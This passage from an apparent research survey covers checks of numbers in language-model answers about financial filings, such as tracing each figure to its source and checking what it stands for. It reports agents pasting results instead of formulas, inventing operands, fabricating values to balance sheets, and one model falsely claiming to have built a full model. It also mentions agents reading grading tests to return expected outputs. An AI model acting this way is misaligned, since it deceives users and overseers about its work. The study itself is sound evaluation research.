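*FinLFQA* also allows a relative difference of 1%. This is reasonable for comparing a model's numbers with those in a reference answer, but far too loose for tracing. Suppose a page prints 50 different numbers, spread evenly over the orders of magnitude. If the checker allows a 1% difference and also ignores factors of a thousand, an invented number has about a 13% chance of matching one of them. It is better to base the tolerance on the digits the program shows. In NumTrace, a number may differ from its source by up to half a unit in its last digit, so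 41.71 billion matches anything from 41.705 to 41.715 billion.

Even a careful automatic check makes mistakes, and in NumTrace nearly all of them were false alarms. A financial analyst reviewed 360 of the agents' numbers after the check had judged them. The analyst found one wrong number among the 329 that the check had passed, and found that 26 of the 31 it had failed were correct. The check passed between 95% and 99% of each agent's numbers, so these false alarms were rare. Still, a developer who uses such a check to discard programs should read some of the discarded ones.

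### Proof-Carrying Numbers

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) gives the most formal account of what a tracing check guarantees. It addresses a simpler problem than checking a financial program, that of a chatbot misreporting a number it has retrieved. For example, a chatbot retrieves the Philippines' economic growth for 2024, 5.7%, from a database and then tells the user 6%.

Under the protocol, the database returns each figure as a claim, which is a record with an identifier, an indicator, a country or other entity, a date, a value and a unit. When the model uses the figure, it must wrap the number in a tag containing the claim's identifier. The software that displays the answer looks up the claim and compares its value with the number in the answer. If they agree, the software adds a mark that the user can hover over to see the source. If they disagree, it shows a warning.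 A number with no tag stays unmarked.

Numbers are therefore unverified by default. The display software adds the mark, so the model can't add it by typing a tick or the word "verified" into the answer.

Each application sets how closely the values must agree. It can require exact equality, allow rounding to a fixed number of decimals, allow equivalents such as K for thousand, or accept a margin if the text has a word like "about". In Solatorio's demonstration, the database held 5.69201612823412 and the model wrote 5.69. The policy required exact equality, so the user saw a warning beside a number that most people would call correct.

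By the soundness theorem, any number the software marks as verified matches at least one claim in the retrieved set under the chosen policy. This holds because the software adds a mark only after it finds such a claim. By a second theorem, a number always stays unverified if its tag is missing, its tag points to no claim, or the comparison fails. Solatorio also shows that loosening the policy never removes a mark, so a developer knows in advance that the count of verified numbers can only stay the same or rise.

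The theorem requires a matching claim, but the claim need not fit the sentence around the number. A model could write about Indonesia but use a correctly tagged figure for the Philippines. The figure would still get the mark, and only a user who hovered over the mark would notice the error. As Solatorio acknowledges, the protocol doesn't test the model's reasoning or the accuracy of the database. It also depends on the model to add the tags. Solatorio reports that early trials went reasonably well but gives no figures.

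The protocol's biggest gap for financial programs is that it covers only numbers that exist in the source. It could verify Garmin's 9,413, 20.01, 8,249 and 9.48, but −399.73 would stay unmarked because no claim contains it. Solatorio suggests extending the protocol to ratios and totals by checking the calculation as well as its inputs.

NumTrace already does this. When an agent reports a calculated number, the scorer checks each input against its source and then repeats the calculation. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 answered $41.71 billion when asked for ExxonMobil's total debt at the end of 2024. The record lists the two inputs, $4,955 million from one table and $36,755 million from another, with the position of each in the filing. They add up to $41,710 million.

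*FinGround* (2026) checks written financial answers without needing the model's own calculation. It picks the formula an answer seems to imply from a library of 47, fetches the operands from table cells and accepts the answer if its own result is within 0.5%. This suits standard ratios, but Garmin's calculation is unusual enough that the library probably lacks it. Even if the library had it, −400 would pass because it falls within the margin. *FinGround* can confirm that an answer follows from the report, but it can't confirm that a given program derived the answer that way.

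### Numbers that the report never prints

Many correct programs contain numbers that are not in the report. Chen and colleagues give the example of adding $1.5 billion to $50 million, where the program needs the number 1,000 to convert billions to millions. Similarly, a program that averages the figures for 2012, 2013 and 2014 has to divide by 3, and there is no reason for a 3 to appear in the report. A check that required every number to come from the report would reject both programs.

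FinQA therefore permits a set of predefined constants, but FinQANet scored only 43.88% on questions whose reference program contains one, compared with 61.24% on all questions. A conversion often adds a step, and longer programs are harder. But FinQANet scored 59.08% on two-step programs in general, so length probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

On the credit facility question, FinQANet wrote `divide(945.5, const_1000)`, which gives 0.9455, instead of 945.5 / (1.4 × 1,000). The program uses the right constant but applies it to the wrong figure, and it omits the 1.4 billion. A tracing check passes this program because 945.5 is in the report and 1,000 is on the list, but the answer check catches the mistake.

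A stricter policy would permit a constant only where its role in the calculation justifies it. A conversion factor would have to link the unit printed in the report to another unit in the calculation, and the divisor in an average would have to equal the number of figures added. Dong and colleagues ask for part of this in their prompt, which tells the model to work out the scale only from explicit cues in the table, the question or the paragraphs.

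The next table compares the two policies. The fixed list here contains the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the powers of ten up to a billion.

| Calculation | Is it sound? | Fixed list | Justified by unit or count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 945.5 / (1.4 × 1,000) | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 945.5 / 1,000, for the same question | No | Accepts | Accepts |
| Four years' revenue added up, then divided by 3 for the average | No | Accepts | Rejects |
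| (9,413 − 9,413) − 4 × 100, for Garmin | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| Receivables / revenue × 365, for the days customers take to pay | Yes | Rejects | Accepts |
| Change from 2011 to 2014, divided by 3 for the yearly average | Yes | Accepts | Rejects |
| 9,413 × 1,000 / 20.01, for the number of Garmin shares | Probably | Accepts | Rejects |

The Garmin calculation that ends in 4 × 100 is a disguised hard-coded answer. It subtracts a reported number, 9,413, from itself to get zero, then builds −400 out of constants on the permitted list. It passes the trace because 9,413 appears in the report. Shortening the list would make this trick harder but would also reject more good programs, so the designer can't fix both problems by adjusting the list. Requiring a reason for each constant solves this case, because the 4 neither converts a unit nor counts anything.

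Tracing every number to the report doesn't catch the error in 945.5 / 1,000. Dividing by 1,000 correctly converts $945.5 million to $0.9455 billion, so the constant is legitimate. The program fails because the answer should be a percentage and the result is an amount of money. To catch that, the checker would have to compare the result's unit with the unit the question requires, which is a role check.

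The stricter policy also wrongly rejects some programs. There are three yearly changes between 2011 and 2014 but only two figures in the subtraction, so a checker that counts figures will reject the 3. It could use the years in the column headings instead. The last Garmin row is harder because the value of the vested shares is written as $9,413, almost certainly in thousands, but the sentence doesn't include the words "in thousands". If no heading elsewhere includes them, the checker has no basis for accepting the 1,000.

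Sometimes the document does not contain the justification. Large US investment managers list their shareholdings every quarter on Form 13F. Values on the form were in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and have been in whole dollars since, so the reader has to know the filing date and the rule. Zhu and colleagues found 13 cases, each covering one manager in one quarter, where the official unit differed from the one implied by share prices. Presumably some managers switched early or late. A checker that followed the rule would approve the wrong conversion in those cases.

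Developers can avoid many constants by taking conversions and counts out of the program. FinQA has an operation that averages a table row, so a program that averages a full row of three years doesn't need to include the 3. Agand's ledger applies the scale in a column's heading when it stores each number. It exempts rows that contain "per share", because a table headed "in millions" usually gives earnings per share in single dollars. The agents in NumTrace choose a scale for each figure in a separate field, and the software does the multiplication. An agent can still choose the wrong scale, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with the $542, but a reviewer can see the chosen scale next to the figure.

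## The case for also checking what each number stands for

A number can come from the report and still be the wrong one for the question. If the Garmin program uses the 2004 option value, $7.28, in place of the 2005 value, it passes a tracing check but returns −662.69 instead of −399.73.

If there is an expected answer, the answer check will catch a number taken from the wrong row or column. But an analyst who asks a new question has no expected answer, and a list of sources only helps if somebody reads the row and column headings for each number, which a role check does automatically.

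### What reviews of model errors found

In early reviews of model errors, the most common mistake was picking the wrong number. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *TAT-LLM*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to list the figures it needs and write an equation, which software then calculates. It answered 64.60% of FinQA's test questions correctly. They reviewed a random sample of 100 wrong answers and gave an example of each type of error:

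| Error | Share | Reference | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong evidence | 48% | 153.7 and 139.9 | 153.7 and 375.0 |
| Wrong operators | 19% | (201 − 125) / 125 | 201 − 125 |
| Missed evidence | 15% | 0.6, 0.5 and 4.7 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| Wrong values in the equation | 10% | (950.4 + 957.4 + 769.1) / 3 | (957.4 + 957.4 + 769.1) / 3 |
| Redundant evidence | 8% | 439,000 and 411,636 | 439,000, 411,636 and 556,000 |

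In the example of wrong evidence, the task is to calculate the percentage change in a company's cash flow hedges from 2010 to 2011. If 153.7 is the 2011 figure, the correct answer is a rise of 9.9%, but the figures the model used give a fall of 59%.

A tracing check would have passed all five examples, assuming that 375.0 and 556,000 were somewhere on the page. A role check would catch the 375.0 and the repeated 957.4. To catch the missing 4.7 or the missing division, the checker would also need the right formula, because the numbers the model used were correct. The redundant figure may not be an error, because the requested average covers three years, 2013 to 2015, and the model used three figures.

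An earlier review in the Program of Thoughts paper found similar results. Chen and colleagues examined 198 arithmetic questions from TAT-QA that Codex had failed. In 47% of them only the values were wrong, in 33% only the logic was wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. They judged the other 5% correct after all. The program therefore used wrong values in about 62% of the 198 questions.

Chen and colleagues also found that descriptive variable names help. When Codex had to name its variables a, b and c, its FinQA accuracy fell from 64.5% to 61.6%. A reader who sees a name like `option_value_2005` knows what the number is supposed to stand for and can spot a mistake more easily. But a model can still assign the wrong number to that name, as in `option_value_2005 = 7.28`.

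The balance of errors looks very different with GPT-4. Khatuya and colleagues reviewed 100 of its FinQA errors and blamed 9% on retrieving the wrong facts, 7% on faulty questions or reference answers, and the rest on logic. In one of the logic errors, GPT-4 gave a signed difference where the reference answer gave only the size of the change. Newer models probably misread tables less often, but the categories don't match those of the earlier reviews, because a program that was given the right row but took the number for the wrong year could count as a logic error here.

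Systems tested in 2026 still make these mistakes. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions on financial documents, describes systems that find the right table but read the wrong row, or find a paragraph about the right company but get the period wrong. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), where AI agents look up financial figures, the most common error was confusing periods. For example, an agent asked for a company's first fiscal quarter may fetch figures for January to March, though the company's fiscal year starts in another month. Agents also confused similar items, such as net revenue and total revenue.

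### Tags in company filings

To check a number's role, software needs a record of what the number stands for, and the wording around the number can provide one. Agand requires at least 30% of the words in a fact's name to appear in the passage the fact came from, ignoring common words such as "net" and "total". This stops a model from giving a real number an invented name. But the passage can be 3,000 characters long, so if it gives both research costs and marketing costs, a model could swap the two and still pass the check.

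US public companies also file their statements in a machine-readable format called XBRL, which labels every number. Martin (2026), in *Reclassified to Conform*, describes the label for a figure that Apple prints as 880. The label contains a tag for the item (ProceedsFromIssuanceOfCommonStock), the period (29 September 2019 to 26 September 2020), the unit (US dollars) and the rounding (to the nearest million). A checker can compare the item, period and unit with the question.

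A filing also specifies which lines add up to which totals, so it can supply some formulas as well as numbers. Martin tested 104,408 of these totals, from 2,826 annual reports by 200 companies, and 87.7% added up exactly. Most of the others were missing a number for at least one part in that period. When every part had a number, 98.7% of the totals added up, allowing for rounding.

Companies can mislabel their own numbers, though, as Palantir did when it attached three years of numbers to the wrong lines. Even a correct label can cover different items in different filings, because companies reorganize their statements. In Apple's report for fiscal 2021, the "Other" line among its financing cash flows is −126 for 2020. In the next year's report, Apple merged a separate line, 880 for 2020, into "Other", which made the 2020 figure 754. Both figures are correct, so a checker has to know which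 filing the question is about.

### How VeriFin checks an answer

Hall, Shome and Eiers (*VeriFin*, 2026) use these labels to decide whether to accept a language model's numerical answer. In their example, the model must give Apple's total operating expenses for fiscal 2025. The income statement lists $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs. The test table hides the total so that the model can't copy it.

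VeriFin first works out what the calculation should be. A language model reads the question and the filing, but not the answer being checked, and proposes a formula and the items, periods and units it needs. VeriFin accepts the formula only if it has a source that no language model wrote. That source can be an operation stated in the question, a total declared in the filing, a formula listed in a registry of 59 standard metrics, or a definition in the filing's text. For example, Apple's filing declares that total operating expenses are the sum of the two lines.

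Next, VeriFin binds each operand to a fact in the filing, in four steps:

1. **Concept.** It finds the tag for the item, first from the filing's declared totals, then from a list of 126 financial concepts, and failing that by comparing the wording of labels.
2. **Period.** It looks for a fact with that tag for the period in the question.
3. **Unit.** It requires the unit to match and converts thousands or millions to the scale of the question.
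4. **Value.** It takes the number from the filing, even if the language model read a different one off the page.

Not every system checks the unit. *AUDITFLOW* (2026), which verifies financial reports, takes the first company-wide fact with the right tag and period. If a company reported the same item in two currencies, that fact could be in the wrong currency.

VeriFin then writes the calculation as a set of conditions. For Apple, in millions of dollars, they are:

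```
research = 34,550
selling_and_admin = 27,601
expected = research + selling_and_admin
|expected − answer| ≤ 0.5
```

The 0.5 is half a unit in the last digit that the filing reports, so it allows only for rounding. A program called Z3 tests whether all the conditions can hold at once. They can if the answer is 62,151, and the verdict is then "verified". If the model mistakenly used the 2024 figure for research spending, 31,370, its answer would be 58,971, which is 3,180 too low, and the verdict would be "violated". A tracing check would pass that calculation, since both numbers are in the table.

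The third verdict is "abstain", which VeriFin gives when it can't find an operand or a source for the formula. It would almost certainly abstain on the Garmin question, because Garmin's 2006 report came out before the tagging requirement began in 2009.

Ordinary subtraction would give the same result as Z3 when every operand is fixed. But Z3 can also identify the conditions that conflict, and Hall and colleagues used this to help models correct rejected answers. On their own dataset, Qwen3-30B corrected 46.3% of its errors on the first try with this feedback and 6.5% with a general request to try again. The two figures come from different sets of errors, so they aren't a controlled comparison. The feedback can also include the filed values and the formula, which leaves the model little to work out.

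Subtracting Apple's operating income from its gross profit gives the same total, 195,201 − 133,050 = 62,151, because operating income is what remains of gross profit after operating expenses. VeriFin accepts the answer from either calculation, while FinQA's program accuracy would reject one of them.

### VeriFin's results

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six language models to three sets of questions. They built the largest set, XBRLFiling, from the annual reports of 28 US companies. The other two sets are numerical questions from FinanceBench, a benchmark on company filings, and TAT-DQA, a version of TAT-QA that uses whole document pages. VeriFin accepted no answer that was known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set. The table shows six of these combinations.

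| Questions | Answers from | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Correct but rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling (600) | Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 0 | 73 | 10 |
| XBRLFiling (600) | Qwen3-30B | 304 | 0 | 63 | 2 |
| XBRLFiling (600) | GPT-5.5 | 560 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| FinanceBench (67) | Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 0 | 7 | 34 |
| FinanceBench (67) | GPT-5.5 | 34 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| TAT-DQA (403) | GPT-5.5 | 282 | 0 | 28 | 80 |

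Some of these zeros are weak evidence. VeriFin accepted only ten of Qwen2.5-7B's answers on FinanceBench. All ten were correct, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of accepted answers that are correct runs from 69.2% to 100%. For GPT-5.5 on XBRLFiling, with 560 accepted answers, it runs from 99.3% to 100%. The 18 combinations also reuse the same three sets of questions, so they are not 18 independent tests.

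VeriFin's results are more impressive when compared with those of a language model acting as judge. From Qwen3-30B's output on XBRLFiling, the judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones.

Checking helps less when the model is stronger. The counts imply that GPT-5.5 answered 597 of the 600 XBRLFiling questions correctly. VeriFin rejected its three wrong answers but also 37 correct ones. A judge did slightly worse, accepting one wrong answer and rejecting about 43 correct ones. Accepting every answer would have been right 99.5% of the time. On TAT-DQA, GPT-5.5 made more mistakes and the judge accepted 31 wrong answers, so a strict checker was more useful there.

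VeriFin rejects correct answers more often than it accepts wrong ones, as one would expect. If it picks the wrong year for an operand, its expected value will be wrong, and it will reject a correct answer. To accept a wrong answer, it usually has to make a mistake that leads to the same wrong number. That could happen if the model that plans the check misreads the question in the same way as the model that answered it, but their results would have to agree to within half a unit.

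XBRLFiling also favors VeriFin. Hall and colleagues made its questions from the totals that filings declare, and VeriFin takes some of its formulas from those totals, so VeriFin rarely had to abstain. On the other two datasets, FinanceBench and TAT-DQA, it abstained on between 18% and 51% of questions. Even these datasets may be easier than usual for VeriFin, because 19 of the 59 metrics in its registry are specific to FinanceBench, and the TAT-DQA questions had to come from companies with tagged filings.

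VeriFin's false rejections came from the same mistakes that a role check is meant to catch in a program. In one case VeriFin compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with facts for fiscal 2026. In another it treated the net value of a company's property and equipment as the gross value, then made an unnecessary adjustment for depreciation. Others came from errors with plus and minus signs. VeriFin abstained because it couldn't find a formula, the evidence or a usable number in the model's answer. In several of those cases the values were in the filing, but VeriFin couldn't connect them to the item in the question.

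### FinGround and near misses

*FinGround* also recalculates answers, using 47 formula templates, but it reads ordinary tables and text, so it doesn't depend on tags. It splits a written answer into separate claims and handles each according to its type. For a claim that states a reported figure, it extracts the value, unit, period and company and looks for a matching table cell.

Its tolerance of 0.5% is much looser than VeriFin's. On Apple's operating expenses, it allows an error of about $311 million, while VeriFin allows half a million dollars. An answer of $62,400 million would pass its test and fail VeriFin's.

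*FinGround* is also weaker on claims that are nearly right. Its detector caught 90.2% of false claims overall, but only 71.4% in a test of 50 claims whose numbers were within 5% of the truth. Most of the claims it missed had percentages off by 0.3 points or less, or amounts off by up to 2%. Stricter numerical thresholds caught 89% of the nearly right claims but raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points.

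This matters for role checks because picking the wrong year often gives a result close to the correct one. If a program adds Apple's 2024 figure for selling and administrative costs, 26,097, to the correct research figure, the total is 60,647, which is only 2.4% too low and looks plausible. VeriFin would reject this total if it had bound both operands correctly. *FinGround* would also reject it if it had found the right formula template and the right cells. In a four-week trial with 24 financial analysts, *FinGround* missed 27 errors, and in about 15 of those the claim was a calculated figure whose operands it had not retrieved.

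A "supported" verdict from *FinGround* means a claim agrees with the retrieved source, which may itself be wrong. VeriFin has the same limit. If a company attaches its numbers to the wrong lines, as Palantir did, both systems may approve an answer that repeats the mistake.

### Whether the program did the calculation

VeriFin, like *FinGround*, checks a stated answer and doesn't require the program that produced it. A program that contains only `return 62151` would therefore get the same verdict as one that adds the two expense lines.

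The table compares three checks on possible programs for the Apple question, with the printed total hidden.

| Program | Tracing check | VeriFin's check of the answer | Role check on the program's operands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34,550 + 27,601 | Pass | Verified | Pass |
| 195,201 − 133,050 | Pass | Verified | Pass, if the checker knows this formula |
| 31,370 + 27,601 | Pass | Violated | Fail |
| Returns 62,151 | Fail | Verified | Fail |

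VeriFin's check is enough for someone who only needs a reliable figure, but someone who wants to reuse the program needs a checker that examines the program itself.

*MoCA-Agent* (2026) controls which numbers can enter a program. It breaks a question into small claims, such as what a particular figure is, and uses a simulated market to decide which to accept. The part that writes the program may cite only accepted claims. In one FinQA question about the debt of the power company AES, two of the nine claims gave an amount as 2,014. This looks like the year 2014 misread as money, and a tracing check would find the number on the page. The market rejected both claims, and the program returned the correct answer, 68.3%. However, another claim was that the answer lies between 68% and 69%. If the part that writes the program is given a claim like that, it has most of the answer before it calculates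 anything.

Agand's system has a small language model audit the finished program. The auditor receives the question, the source text, the program and the answer, and is told to check the inputs and the logic but not the arithmetic. To make training examples, Agand takes correct programs, swaps one operand for another number from the same text, then reruns the program and updates the answer to match. Applied to the Garmin program, this swap could produce the version with $7.28. Other examples take a figure from a neighboring cell or change the year in the question. None of the methods Agand describes replaces a calculation with its result, so the auditor isn't deliberately trained to spot hard-coded answers. Agand gives no accuracy figures for the auditor.

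Alternatively, the program itself could state the role of each number, using the tags in the filing:

```python
def answer(filing):
    research = filing.get("ResearchAndDevelopmentExpense",
                          year=2025, unit="USD")
    selling = filing.get("SellingGeneralAndAdministrativeExpense",
                         year=2025, unit="USD")
    return research + selling
```

A tracing check can confirm that the output depends on the two lookups, and a role check can compare each tag, year and unit with what the question requires. *FormaFin* does something similar when it checks loan formulas against a list of parameters. The role check needs tagged numbers, so it can't be used on Garmin's report or the other older reports in FinQA. Even with tags, if a question asks for "revenue" and the filing has tags for both net and total revenue, a person or program still has to decide which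 one the analyst meant.

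## How often models write in answers or invent figures

Tracing checks and role checks take work to build, and both reject some correct programs. Anyone who scores only the answer is assuming, in effect, that hard-coded answers and invented figures are too rare to justify that work and those mistaken rejections. Most of the recent evidence on how often they occur comes from a related task, in which an AI agent (a language model that uses tools such as a code interpreter over many steps) builds a whole financial spreadsheet.

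### Invented operands, copied answers and pasted results

Suppose somebody deletes the 2005 option value, $9.48, from Garmin's table. If a model fills the gap with a plausible 9.50, it has invented an operand. The program still calculates an answer, but one of its inputs does not come from the report.

Suppose the table is intact and the program is just `return -399.73`. The model may have copied the expected answer, or it may have calculated the result correctly in its reasoning or in another program and pasted it in. The program is identical in both cases, so counting hard-coded answers can't distinguish them. A tracing check rejects the program in either case, and it also rejects the 9.50 unless that number happens to appear elsewhere on the page.

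The difference matters because a pasted result gives the reader a correct number without the working, while a copied answer gives no reason to think the model could have answered the question.

### Spreadsheets full of pasted results

*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 18 agents on tasks from financial modeling competitions and training courses. A language model graded the agents' workbooks, partly on whether they contained typed-in numbers that should have been formulas. On that criterion, the model agreed with human experts for 21 of the 24 workbooks the experts also graded.

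One task that Yen and colleagues gave Claude through its website was a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows. Claude filled the output columns with numbers instead of formulas. The numbers were correct because Claude had run the simulation outside the spreadsheet and pasted in the results. The workbook would have passed a check of its answers, but the grader failed it because nobody could audit the logic.

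The versions of Claude and ChatGPT that work inside Excel also tended to type in values, as did ChatGPT Pro. Yen and colleagues found that these values were usually right, so in most of the hard-coding they describe, the models seem to have calculated the values and then pasted in the results.

Correct values aren't enough in a spreadsheet, because people change the assumptions. Take a small example:

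| Row | Item | Cell contains | Cell shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orders | 1000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | Price | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Revenue | =B1*B2 | 5,000 |

If a manager changes the price to 6, a revenue cell with a formula recalculates and shows 6,000. If the agent had typed 5000 into that cell instead, it would still show 5,000, and every profit or tax figure based on it would also be out of date. In Yen and colleagues' most extreme example, Claude's Excel version typed in an entire financial model this way. It entered 2019 revenue as a fixed $4,957.2 million instead of calculating it by multiplying orders by price.

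The spreadsheet standard is stricter than a tracing check. In another workbook, Claude typed the ratio 0.26 into a formula for overhead costs instead of referring to the table of assumptions that already contained it. Yen and colleagues count that as hard-coding, but a tracing check would accept it because the number has a source.

Counts of typed-in numbers and missing formulas can overstate how often models write in answers. GPT-5.4 typed plain numbers into 24.7% of the cells on its answer sheets, but especially in lookup tables for multiple-choice questions, where typing in the options is reasonable. Out of more than 200 tasks, Kimi K2.5 wrote no formulas on 39 and Grok 4.20 wrote none on 12. Kimi also left many answer sheets empty, so some of its 39 workbooks were probably unfinished rather than full of pasted numbers.

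Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, found the same habit in longer tasks, such as modeling a buyout of Electronic Arts, which took human experts about 18 hours per task. Finance professionals graded the work of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and human experts on ten of the 25 tasks, using a scoring guide that first screens out any workbook made up entirely of fixed values. Both agents often replaced formulas with fixed values, so their workbooks looked complete but couldn't be updated. The graders thought six of Opus 4.6's ten workbooks would be quicker to rebuild than to repair, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and one of the humans'. These judgments cover every kind of fault, so they don't measure how often the agents hard-coded values.

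### A rate from 1,011 workbooks

The clearest rate comes from *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026 they gave 24 agents the same 48 tasks. For each task, an agent received three years of a company's accounts and had to forecast the next five years and estimate what a share was worth. The agents completed 1,011 of the 1,152 attempts.

The prompt required the agents to make every forecast a live formula, and explicitly ruled out calculating a value in Python and writing it in as a number. Software then measured formula density, the share of numbers in the forecast area that come from formulas. A workbook below 90% could score at most 50 out of 100, however good the rest was. The table groups the agents by how often their workbooks fell below 90%. The counts in the last column follow from each agent's percentage.

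| Share of an agent's workbooks below 90% | Agents | Completed workbooks | Below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol | 330 | 0 |
| 2–4% | 8, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 368 | 11 |
| 8–16% | 4, including Gemini 3.5 Flash | 182 | 20 |
| 19–38% | Step 3.7 Flash, Qwen3 Coder, Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS-120B | 131 | 34 |
| All | 24 | 1,011 | 65 |

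The overall rate is 6.4%, but it varies widely between agents. The three agents with the highest overall scores had no such workbooks, and the four agents in the bottom group produced more than half of them. Software also rejected ten workbooks before scoring because they had almost no forecast formulas or, in seven cases, none. Including them would raise the rate to about 7%.

Formula density does not detect numbers typed inside formulas. In a workbook that DeepSeek v4-flash built for Verizon, all 314 forecast cells contained formulas, but those formulas included 20 typed-in numbers, such as a multiplier of 0.08. This measure can also penalize normal practice. Lu and colleagues found that forecasts in professional brokers' models are only about 92–94% formulas, because analysts legitimately type in their assumptions.

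### Figures with no source

One workbook that failed the density test also contained invented figures. Step 3.7 Flash, modeling the tobacco company Altria, gave goodwill as 15,000, other non-current assets as 5,000 and other current assets as 500 in every year from 2022 to 2029. None of these numbers was in the accounts it had received. The model colored them blue, the color analysts use for genuine inputs.

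The workbook failed because only 233 of its 269 forecast numbers came from formulas. If the agent had used formulas for ten more cells, the workbook would have passed even with the invented goodwill figure of 15,000 still in it. A tracing check would have searched the report for that figure.

Part of the problem came from the task. The agents had to build a full balance sheet, but the accounts gave only total assets, liabilities and equity, plus cash and debt. Any agent that included a line for goodwill had to estimate it. It should have labeled the number as an estimate, but an unlabeled estimate in a forecast is much less serious than an invented figure in an answer about last year's accounts.

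The agents' discount rates give some idea of how freely they estimate. A discount rate converts future cash into its value today, and an analyst is supposed to derive it from the company's circumstances. In 532 agent workbooks that stated one, 40% of the rates were exact multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% in 120 professional workbooks. A gap that large suggests that many agents picked a convenient rate instead of deriving one, though round numbers don't prove it.

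Lu and colleagues also required a source for every key assumption, and software checked whether each cited cell existed and wasn't empty. Based on the percentages, about 110 workbooks failed, or roughly 13% of the 829 that came with a file of assumptions. Two of the failures came from Claude Opus 4.8, which had no workbooks below the density threshold. A number cited to an empty cell may still be right, because the figure may be elsewhere, as with the FinQA citations that Xu and colleagues tested. But broken citations were more common than hard-coded forecasts, and they are closer to what a tracing check is meant to catch.

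Krumdick and colleagues report that agents often balanced their balance sheets with implausible, fabricated values. A company's assets must equal its liabilities plus its equity. If they don't, the financial model contains a mistake, and a made-up number of the right size will hide it. This is the spreadsheet evidence closest to a program written to match an expected answer, because the exact condition for passing the check is known in advance.

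Agents don't always do this. In the study by Lu and colleagues, about 280 of the 1,011 workbooks had balance sheets that didn't balance. The Verizon workbook had a page of checks that showed "FAIL" for all five forecast years, with a gap that grew from $83 billion to $96 billion, and the agent submitted it anyway. The error is serious, but anyone who opens the file can see it.

Fabricated answers seem to be rarer. On one hard competition task, Grok 4.20 added no formulas and made up the numerical answers, but reported that it had built a complete 30-year model. Yen and colleagues did not see this pattern in any other model.

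### A missing opening balance

Questions about a report can also leave a model short of a figure. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Multi-Hop Calculation and Safe Abstention in Financial Numerical Reasoning*, illustrate this with a question about how much a company's return on equity grew from 2023 to 2024. Return on equity is profit divided by the average of equity at the start and end of the year. The report gives profit for both years and equity at the end of both years, but not equity at the start of 2023. In their example, the model assumes that it was $1,900 million and carries on:

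```
2024:  500 / ((2,500 + 2,200) / 2)  =  21.3%
2023:  420 / ((2,200 + 1,900) / 2)  =  20.5%
Growth in return on equity          =   3.9%
```

The result depends heavily on the invented figure, equity at the start of 2023, though it looks plausible because the other four figures are real and the formula is correct. Return on equity would have grown by 8.9% if starting equity had been $2,100 million, but fallen by 1.2% if it had been $1,700 million, so the result can't show even whether the company's return improved.

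A tracing check would reject this program unless 1,900 appeared elsewhere in the report. The model should have said that the question has no answer. Jiang and colleagues test whether models decline to answer such questions. They take questions from existing datasets and change the company, the year or the measure so that the report no longer contains the information needed. The $1,900 million example illustrates how an invented operand gets into a calculation, but it does not show how often this happens.

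### How much of this applies to FinQA

The spreadsheet rates probably overstate how often models write in answers in short programs. Pasting in the results of a 1,000-row simulation is much less work than writing the formulas. But writing `9413 / 20.01` is barely more work than writing 470.41, and most FinQA questions need only one such step. Yen and colleagues noticed that the Excel agents hard-coded values mostly on the harder tasks, which fits this explanation.

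There is also less need to invent an operand in FinQA than in a forecast, which requires assumptions that no report contains. FinQA's annotators wrote each question from a page that already had the figures. But a model may be given only an extract from the page, as FinQANet is. If the extract leaves out a necessary figure, a current model could invent one, as in the return-on-equity example.

Pasted results are harder to rule out. Spreadsheet agents paste results because they can calculate them in Python and then write them to the workbook. A model that works out a FinQA answer in its reasoning before it writes the program could similarly put that answer straight into the program.

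How often a model copies answers depends on what it can see. The spreadsheet agents mostly had no target to copy, so their behavior is weak evidence of what a model does when it can see the expected answer. Programming agents can sometimes open the tests that will grade them and write a program that returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. A rate of copying measured in these agents would probably be too high for a model that sees only the report and the question. It would be a better estimate for Dong and colleagues' teacher model, which had the derivations in its prompt.

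Of the FinQA and TAT-QA studies described so far, Xu and colleagues' comes closest to directly counting how often models hard-code answers or invent figures. When their model answered correctly, the figures it used were on the page, even if it cited the wrong place for them. This suggests that few, if any, of those answers used invented operands. But the model could supply only two operands and an operation, so it had little opportunity to hard-code an answer, much less than a model that writes free Python has.

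Strong current models that can't see the answer probably invent operands or copy answers only rarely when writing FinQA programs, and paste in results somewhat more often. This guess about short programs rests mostly on evidence from long spreadsheets, and a fairly cheap experiment could measure the actual rates.

### The count that would settle it

In the experiment, several current models would write Python for FinQA's 1,147 test questions. Researchers would keep the programs that pass the answer check and trace every number that affects the output. Programs that fail the answer check matter less because the existing score already marks them wrong. People would then have to read the programs that the tracing check rejects. Most of the numbers that NumTrace's automatic check failed were correct, so a count made without this review could be several times too high.

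To separate the behaviors, the researchers could run the same questions under different conditions:

| Condition | Program that reveals the behavior | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Report and question only | Returns −399.73 as a literal | A pasted result, or an answer memorized from FinQA |
| A false expected answer in the prompt, such as −412.60 | Returns −412.60 | A copied answer |
| The $9.48 deleted from the report | Calculates with 9.50 | An invented operand |

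The false answer helps reveal pasting because a model that does the calculation has no reason to arrive at −412.60. The researchers could separate pasting from memory in the first condition by adding questions about reports published after the model's training.

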